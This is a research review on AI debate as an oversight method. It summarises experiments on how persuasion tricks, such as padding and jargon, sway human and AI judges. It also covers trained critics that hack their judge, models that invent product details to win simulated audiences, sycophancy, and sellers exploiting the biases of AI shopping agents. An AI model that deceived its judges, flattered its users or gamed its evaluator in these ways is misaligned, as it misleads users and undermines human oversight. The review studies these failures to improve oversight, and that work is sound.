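Six AI models screened the debates before any person saw them. Liu and colleagues kept a version with a trick only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the side using the trick and none switched away. They had the other versions rewritten. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. Training a debater also selects for tricks that win, so the screening makes these debates more like those a trained debater would produce.

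The second limit, that the opponent couldn't respond to the tricks, matters more for the question of competition. To create each version, the researchers rewrote the argument and rebuttal of the side using the trick but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never pointed out that an argument was padded or that a technical term added nothing, and its rebuttal answered the original argument instead of the one the judge read. The experiment shows that these tricks can work when the opponent doesn't object to them, but not what happens when it can. It also had no group that read only one side, so it can't show whether the opponent's speeches weakened the tricks at all.

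Judges were poor at noticing the tricks on their own. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a debate with a trick said they had noticed biased behavior, but so did 49% of those who had read one without. Only 30% identified the side using the trick, and 11% identified the trick itself.

The people who correctly identified the side using the trick had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it. But they identified the side after voting, and people may find more bias in a side they have just rejected. They were also no more accurate than the others. That isn't surprising, because the side using the trick was right half the time, and a judge who marks it down for style will sometimes reject the truth.

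Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. This gap was larger than the effect of any trick. Liu and colleagues attribute it to speaking order. However, each story had the same speaking order in all 17 versions, so the two stories in which the correct debater spoke first may just have been easier.

### People who start with the wrong belief

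Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested mistaken beliefs about scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. They first asked the judge a general question, such as whether anyone has developed reliable supersonic aircraft, and then a narrower one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. People who think such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower question over three rounds, and the judge answered it again.

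Among the 92 people who read a debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

The two groups started ten points apart, so their gains are hard to compare directly. Separating people by whether they began with the right answer is more informative.

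| First answer | Changed it after a debate | Changed it after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

A lone consultant corrected mistaken people about as often as a debate did. But it also persuaded nearly half of those who had the right answer to abandon it, which seldom happened when an opponent defended that answer.

Debate reduced the influence of the general belief without removing it. People whose general belief was wrong went from 20% correct to 44%, and the rest went from 62% to 70%. In a separate test, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, and they were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since the result is close to the one for the question the debate covered. With so few people, though,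 it is also compatible with guessing. The evidence that debate helped people answer the question it covered is stronger than the evidence that it corrected their general belief.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people hold stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. The judges could question the AI debaters, who could cite sources.

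Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are debate's advantage over consultancy, and the smaller one is not statistically significant. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, but consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs by about 7 points and raised that of sceptics by 5.

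The opponent again helped most by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The study is a weaker test of prior beliefs than its subject suggests, because the sceptics were right 62% of the time before any debate, almost as often as the others. Their general views seem to have had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims.

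### Trusting an AI that is usually right

Unlike the judges in these two studies, someone checking a real AI system may know that it is usually right, and knowing this can bias the check.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4. The participants knew that most of the answers were correct. They spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, and half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

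The people with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer without checking would have worked as well. On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

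An opponent could have supplied that reasoning. Recchia and colleagues had tested a simple version of this in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who could only chat with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, at 75%. Those who also read one short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so reading both sides may have helped, but their accuracy was not significantly different from the model's. The researchers did not test longer debates, and they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own answer.

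### AI judges with the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. In some runs, they instructed half the judges to hold the right general belief and half to hold the wrong one.

| Judge | Right before and after, no assigned belief | Right before and after, assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
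| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

The gains were statistically significant for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, although debate did lower the accuracy of some judges. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had the worst result, with its accuracy falling from 72% to 48% without an assigned belief.

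Models assigned the wrong belief responded to the debate in different ways, which the averages obscure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, so the debate corrected some of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, while copies of both with the right belief became more accurate. In these two models, reading both sides entrenched whichever belief the judge started with. However, they may only have been playing the assigned role, since the instructions asked them to answer from that point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

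AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debates in which both debaters knew those details, compared with 77.3% when neither did. Letting both debaters tailor their arguments to the judge did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concerns a critic that reads a solution to a programming or logic problem and decides for itself whether to agree. The measure of success is macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores for identifying right answers and wrong ones. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

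*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers. With mathematics included, adding a critic helped in five of eight pairings.

One of those successes depends on which baseline is used. In mathematics, the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.68 when the proposer argued for its own solution and 0.75 when a critic also took part. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution without any arguments, so the critic only made up for the harm from the proposer's advocacy.

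The judges also relied heavily on the critic. The judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still think the judge is probably approving what the critic says despite being told to check it, which would replace the judge's errors with the critic's.

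A commenter on their post objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and resembles a grader with extra help. The researchers agreed that their critic isn't adversarial, so the results are more informative about second opinions than about rivals.

### Judges who discuss their verdicts

Discussion among judges can worsen their biases. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge compared two answers and then discussed its verdict with an AI critic, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree. The researchers tested whether the verdict stayed the same when they made an irrelevant change, by swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one, or claiming that most people preferred one. They also tried asking the judge to reason before deciding.

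Verdicts became less stable after the first round of discussion in every pairing of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, 82% of its verdicts on one set of questions stayed the same when the order was changed. After one round of discussion with another copy of itself, 72% did. Further rounds did not consistently restore stability.

This measure counts any change of verdict, including a switch away from the answer that became longer. A critic that pushes the judge to reconsider could therefore make its verdicts more random without making them more biased, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart. But the critic's own bias does seem to matter. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an ordinary critic reduced the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were reordered from 79% to 67%. With a critic modified to ignore order, the share was 82%.

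Stability fell less when another AI judge read several independent verdicts and then chose one or wrote its own. On average, it was only slightly lower than for a single judge. Ma and colleagues found that a larger pool of verdicts reduced the effect of order but did not consistently reduce the other biases.

Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. They sorted people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and took the majority's answer as the group's. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. In a separate experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% before the debate to 63% after it, and was 62% after the discussion.

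Voting amplifies whatever the debate has done to the individual judges. If three people each have a chance p of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.58 this is 0.62, but at p = 0.41 it is only 0.37.

Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting, and requiring them to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The judges tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

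Discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed different models with different assigned backgrounds, but lowered it from 51% to 48% when all seven were Claude. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't tell which one helped, and they did not test voting in mixed panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

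### Why an opponent helps with some errors and not others

Debate has produced its largest gains when the judge lacks a fact that the debaters can supply. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read and quote. Rahman and colleagues report that human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy tends to shrink when the judge can also read the text.

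Carro and colleagues attribute people's larger gains from the same debates to what the judges already knew. The people didn't know the history of supersonic flight, whereas the AI judges had probably learned it in training and had little left to gain. Models that erred because of an assigned belief did not lack information.

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because the judges of the detective debates hadn't read the stories either, and they did no better than chance. In those debates, both sides used the same true facts but disagreed about what they meant. Large pockets and marks in a carpet each fit an account of a theft, so neither side could settle the dispute with a quotation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, too, facts open to several interpretations do little to help a judge. For the detective debates, the researchers had also picked the innocent suspect whom earlier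 readers found most suspicious.

Whether a debate corrects a judge also depends on the kind of error. Debaters who argue for the truth will often contradict a judge's false belief in making their case, without knowing that the judge holds it. In one of the supersonic debates, the debater on the true side mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, which is enough to correct a judge who thinks no such aircraft ever flew. But arguing the case doesn't correct a judge's taste for long speeches or jargon unless the opponent points it out.

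In the detective debates, the opponent had no chance to reply to the padded speech, while Rahman and colleagues' debaters could answer both each other and the judge. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics could also respond to the proposer's solution, and the proposer then relied less on its tricks. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much the chance to reply contributed. A direct test would be to rerun the detective debates with an opponent that reads the padded speech before writing its rebuttal, and compare the shift with the original 8.6 points.

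## Competition for users, votes and sales

Companies that sell chatbots, and sellers who use AI to write advertisements, usually compete without debating each other. Each makes its own offer, and a user, voter or shopper picks one. That person is the judge, and their biases help decide who wins.

A seller who can't reply to a rival's pitch can copy the rival's tricks but can't expose them to the buyer. Copying works for padding, but an honest seller can match a made-up claim only by making one up too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model in training hacked the judge faster when two solutions competed without a critic.

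Firms can still publicly warn customers about their rivals. But as with the hotels, a customer who believes the warning might not buy from the firm that gave it.

### Pitches that never meet

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each task, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both and each chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one most of them preferred. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

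The audience saw only the two messages, so it couldn't tell a real detail from an invented one. After training with text feedback, a model wrote a pitch praising a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the original material. The table gives the results for text feedback.

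| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The paper reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Its summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs, and deception rose only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3-point sales gain. The 14% increase is a rise from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17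 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation, so success didn't always depend on deceiving the audience. The results also varied with how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

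Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to recognise a fabrication and punish it, which their simulated audience could rarely do.

The experiment shows that having a competitor didn't prevent the deception, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry. No audience rated one message at a time, so the same deception might have appeared if the models had been trained for approval without a competitor.

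### Rankings by popular vote

Chatbot makers face a similar contest on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site calculates each model's strength, θ, from the votes, using the same formula as a reward model in RLHF, where the probability that model A beats model B is σ(θ_A − θ_B). A high ranking is good publicity, so companies have a reason to supply whatever voters like, including long and heavily formatted answers.

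In 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described in *Does Style Matter?* They added the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β × (style of A − style of B)).

They measured an answer's style by its length and by how many headings, lists and bold phrases it had, with a separate β for each. Length had by far the largest effect. They could estimate each β from the votes because a model's answers vary in style from one question to the next. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the formula attributes the extra wins to length.

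In an invented example, models A and B are equally strong, A's answers are one unit longer and β is 0.4. A then wins 60% of the votes. The correction gives the two models equal scores. Without it, A would appear about 70 points stronger on the site's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The correction offsets the bias in the ranking, but voters still prefer long answers, so a company that trains a model directly on users' votes will teach it to write at length. The correction also covers only the features that the operators measure, so a model can gain from flattery or false confidence. It can also overcorrect, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

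*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site also let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. The researchers also tested this on the real site, where selective reporting helped even when the versions were identical.

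If a company enters several identical versions of an AI system in a public vote and keeps only the highest score, the gain is luck, and more votes would reduce it. If the versions differ, the company also learns which one voters prefer. When voters share a bias, that may be the version that exploits the bias best.

### How much flattery users want

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users and agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it,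 although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

Experiments have produced mixed results on what users want. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants trusted a flattering AI more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, but its advice made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

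*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

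Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and people also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy. But they didn't rate the flattering versions higher than the ordinary one. The questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no right answer, so these people weren't knowingly choosing an inaccurate assistant. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

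Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found that extra flattery didn't make an AI more appealing to users. Their 1,500 participants made economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For a more flattering version, the gap was 59 points. People found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was marginally significant.

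These results fit together if users like about as much flattery as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter. Naveed and Fain found a penalty for flattering less than usual and no reward for flattering more. A company competing for approval would then have a reason to make an extreme flatterer less flattering and a blunt assistant more agreeable.

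The models on the market are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency did not increase significantly among models released since 2024. They conclude that companies may already have matched the level users prefer. This is evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, but it doesn't show that competition sets the level, because a monopolist that followed user ratings could reach the same level. The theorems by Collina and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they leave out biased users.

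That level of flattery may do little harm in many decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary AI brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. The researchers suggest that the AI's information outweighed its flattery. After talking to the more flattering version, the two groups were about as far apart as people who had consulted no AI. The researchers warn that flattery might do more damage on questions about people's identity or self-image.

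*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot is flattering them. This user adopts a false belief much less often than one who suspects nothing, but sometimes still does. When the chatbot flatters too much, the user notices and stops trusting it. If users' ratings discourage extreme flattery, moderate flattery may therefore remain because it is harder to detect.

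### AI agents as biased buyers

When an AI agent shops for someone, sellers compete to exploit the agent's biases instead of the person's. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed three AI models a mock online shop with eight products in two rows, shuffled at random. All three models favored the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference.

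Sellers can also gain by changing their wording. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was choosing headphones, an appeal to authority was worth about as much as a 20% difference in price.

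These biases differ between models and can change when a model is updated. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller who has learned to exploit one version of an agent may have to start again with the next, but a popular agent repeats the same error for every customer.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers and the platform that ranks their products both learn to exploit an agent. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. They choose how manipulatively to describe their products and how much to pay for prominence. The platform decides how far those payments affect the ranking, which products receive a badge, and whether to display decoys that make another product look better. The sellers and the platform learn by trial and error, without communicating.

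The agent is a formula with biases based on measurements of real models. It gives each product a score:

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges, decoys and manipulative wording.

The agent is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. First place adds 1.30 to the score, far more than any difference in quality or price between the sellers. The table shows what buyers gain, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

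| Who learns | Buyers' average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects were independent, they would add up to a loss of 17.4%. The actual loss was more than double that, because sellers could now buy the positions where manipulative wording works best. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that considered only quality and price, the extra loss fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

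Sellers who learned on their own helped buyers because the platform still ranked by quality. Affonso suggests that better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more persuasion, which steered the agent towards better products. When Affonso fixed the weight of payments in the ranking, the sellers' learning still helped buyers at a weight of two thirds and harmed them only when payments alone decided the ranking.

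The agent's bias towards the top of the list is useful when the platform ranks products honestly. Given the simulation's qualities and prices, a buyer who picked products at random would gain only about 0.14 on average. The agent gives quality little weight, but it does much better than this because it follows the platform's ranking. The same bias makes the agent easy to exploit once the platform sells the top places.

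The simulation leaves out two kinds of competition that might protect buyers. Sellers can't cut their prices, so buyers get no equivalent of the discount on the hotel room. There is also only one platform, which earns its money from sellers' payments and never loses a shopper by ranking products badly. Adding sellers didn't solve the problem, since buyers still lost 20% when there were 36 sellers.

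### What users gain from comparing and switching

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng et al., 2026) simulates several platforms competing for the same shopper. The shopper's AI agent asks each platform to propose a product, ranks the proposals and shows the shopper a shortlist. The researchers based the requests on real Amazon purchases, so they could track whether a product the customer had liked reached the shortlist. That product was among the candidates about 20% of the time when the shopper had to choose one platform in advance, and nearly 90% of the time when the agent consulted all the platforms.

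Comparing offers also rewarded exaggeration. A third of the proposals used confident language that emphasized a product's strengths and could downplay its weaknesses, without inventing facts. These proposals took 73% to 78% of the top places. Hong and colleagues then let the agent remember whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience. The exaggerated proposals' share of the top places fell to between 36% and 41%, close to their share of all proposals, and shoppers bought the suitable product more often.

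The models of hidden fees mostly left out this reputation effect. It depends on the buyer finding out that a claim was misleading, which is easier with a watch case than with flattering advice about a quarrel. The platforms in the simulation also kept the same style of pitch throughout, so they couldn't look for exaggerations the shopper would never notice.

A buyer can also use an AI agent against the seller's tricks. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, assistants that could cancel unwanted add-ons initially saved their users $13.30 a day. After sellers adjusted their prices, the saving fell to $8.70, of which $3.70 came from assistants making sure that users got a car at all, which is unrelated to hidden fees. Sellers could also prevent most cancellations by requiring customers to cancel by phone. Only 13% of assisted renters then cancelled in time, compared with 97% of renters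 with these assistants overall.

Chatbot users can switch too, and they seem to reward usefulness. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Extra flattery made a much smaller difference. Competition for these users gives companies more reason to build better models than to remove faults that users like or don't notice.

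Asking a second chatbot can catch an error that only the first one makes. It is less likely to help with flattery, because all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned towards the view the user had expressed. A user could instead keep that view private, or present the other side's case as their own. Naveed and Fain similarly described 1,591 personal conflicts, once from each side. In about a quarter of these conflicts, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini told both people that they weren't in the wrong.

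## Changing the contest or the judge

A developer who finds that debaters are exploiting a judge's biases can change the rules of the debate or change the judge. Most proposed rule changes target an advantage that only one side has, such as the critic having the last word, while changes to the judge aim to reduce the biases themselves.

### Limits on what a critic can write

The evidence is stronger for the word limit that Kenton and colleagues set for their critics than for the other rule changes, because they trained models with and without the limit. But the limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

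Some tricks fit within fifty words. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues added flattery, appeals to pity, claims that most people agreed and other persuasive language to otherwise identical solutions to mathematics problems. AI judges then scored wrong solutions up to 8% higher on average.

Developers can also limit what debaters say. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues told both sides not to invent facts and not to introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. Such rules are meant to keep debaters from making up facts at the last minute, when nobody can answer them. The rules did not stop jargon or padding, which don't require false facts. Someone would also have to enforce the rules during training.

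### Who speaks last

The critic in the experiment on MATH problems learned to save its attack for its final turn. The researchers suggested having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, but had not yet tried it.

Carro and colleagues had debaters make their statements simultaneously in every round, because earlier work had found that speaking in turn can favor the second speaker. They also swapped the order of the arguments on the page. But their debaters were not in training and got no reward for saving an attack until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether simultaneous statements would restrain a trained critic.

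When both sides make their statements simultaneously, neither can answer the other's last one, so a false claim in it goes unchallenged. Both sides have the same opportunity to make such a claim, which may offset the advantage but doesn't help the judge spot the falsehood.

### A penalty for false objections

Another suggestion from the MATH experiment is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, because the critic in that experiment had nothing to lose by inventing one. This is also untried.

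A little arithmetic shows what the penalty needs. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the critic and keeping quiet is worth nothing. A false objection persuades the judge with probability p, and the proposer exposes it with probability d, which costs the critic a penalty F. A true objection persuades the judge with probability v, but with probability w the judge wrongly believes that it is spurious. The penalty deters false objections without deterring true ones if

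p/d < F < v/w.

If p is 0.4 and d is 0.5, the penalty has to be above p/d, or 0.8. If v is 0.7 and w is 0.2, true objections are still worth making as long as the penalty is below v/w, or 3.5, which leaves a wide range of usable penalties. But if the judge can't tell true objections from false ones, the two ratios are equal and no penalty works. The penalty therefore works only if the judge can recognize a spurious objection once the proposer has replied.

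Who receives the penalty also matters. Giving it to the proposer keeps the total reward constant, but gives the proposer a reason to call every objection spurious. If nobody receives it, the game is no longer constant-sum. The researchers were unsure whether such repairs would produce a robust set of rules or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

An online discussion of debate included an example of a badly set reward. One participant suggested allowing a debater to tell the judge to stop reading its opponent, after which the debater would have a 25% chance of winning. Another pointed out that, under this rule, an opponent who was manipulating the judge would win 75% of the time even when caught.

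### Pinning an opponent down

Some rule changes help the honest side against an evasive opponent. In human debates that OpenAI organized in 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of the later argument, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit. AISI lists repeating this test with people as an open problem, because researchers can't save a copy of a person's state of mind.

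*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with arguments whose flaw is too hard to find. It uses a game like the one Guan and Hou's small models learned to exploit. The side that estimates how likely each part of a claim is to be true doesn't have to locate the flaw. The paper's guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't drastically change the conclusion. The game is meant to protect an honest debater from an impossible search. Even if it does, it doesn't change the judge's own biases.

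### Letting the critic overrule the judge

All these rules still rely on the judge to answer the final question correctly. Hilton and Irving (May 2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, propose a rule that doesn't. It lets the critic replace some of the judge's answers, and accepts a claim only if it survives. The protocol has five steps:

1. The debaters break a claim into smaller questions, until they reach questions that a person can answer.
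2. The developers assume that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such questions. They don't need to know which ones.
3. The critic chooses a rule for marking questions. It can mark at most a fraction ε of them.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the critic supplies whatever answer it likes, and this replaces the person's answer.
5. The proposer wins only if the claim still follows from the answers.

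The critic can mark exactly the questions the person gets wrong and fill in the right answers, in which case a false claim fails. But the critic can also replace right answers with wrong ones if that weakens the proposer's case more, so a true claim has to hold up against this too. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

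Suppose a claim is true if at least six of ten yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, and each question counts equally. With ε at 0.1, the judge gets at most one question wrong and the critic can replace one answer. The critic will always use the replacement to turn a yes into a no.

| Questions whose true answer is yes | Is the claim true? | Yes answers from the judge | Yes answers left after the critic's change | Does the claim survive? |
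|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5 | Never |
| 6 | Yes | 5 to 7 | 4 to 6 | Only if the judge errs in its favor |
| 7 | Yes | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 | Unless the judge errs against it |
| 8 | Yes | 7 to 9 | 6 to 8 | Always |

Without the critic's change, a judge who wrongly answered yes to one question could accept the false claim in the top row. The change blocks every false claim, but it also makes some true claims fail because they have no margin for error. A claim that needs all ten answers to be yes fails every time, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

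*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also concerns how easily changed answers can overturn a conclusion. It proves that a measure of this, fractional block sensitivity, determines which problems debate can settle efficiently when the debaters break questions into parts and can only ask for a person's answers. The measure counts the separate groups of answers that would each change the conclusion if reversed, with partial credit for groups that overlap. It is 10 for a true claim that needs all ten answers to be yes, and about 2.7 for a claim that needs six yes answers and has eight. The critic in that protocol only has to work out which answers matter most to the conclusion, not which ones are wrong.

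Hilton and Irving's protocol is harder to run than the example suggests, because a rule that covers every question a debate might reach is far too large to write down. They suggest saving a copy of the critic before the debate starts and asking it about each question as it comes up. Developers would reset the copy every time so that it couldn't adapt its answers, and would test it on sample questions to check that it didn't mark too many. But the copy would need to have planned its whole strategy before the debate began, which could be very hard. The protocol is theoretical, and Hilton and Irving report no experiment with it.

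### A fraction of which questions?

The main difficulty is deciding which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a trained debater that benefits from the judge's errors will steer the debate towards the questions that produce them.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 out of 1,000 ordinary questions, and dishonest proposers learn to steer debates so that 40% of the questions the debates reach are among those 10. If developers measure ε on the questions that debates reach, they can collect as many examples as they like. But the judge is wrong on 40% of those questions, and a critic that can replace only 1% of the answers can't correct that many errors.

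If developers measure ε on ordinary questions instead, the critic can mark all ten bad questions, however often debates reach them. The protocol then works as intended if the developers know what ordinary questions look like and are right about the 1%. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that developers may not know what ordinary questions look like, and that either way the error limit is an assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that AI systems may make different mistakes from people, so experience with ordinary questions may be a poor guide.

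A commenter on the post pointed out that measuring against ordinary questions also makes it easier for the critic to block the truth. Suppose the judge can correctly say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. The critic can therefore mark all the relevant ones and replace the answers, so the proposer can establish a true claim only if it can prove it without the judge's help. This assumes that the critic chooses its rule after seeing the question, which the commenter wasn't sure about.

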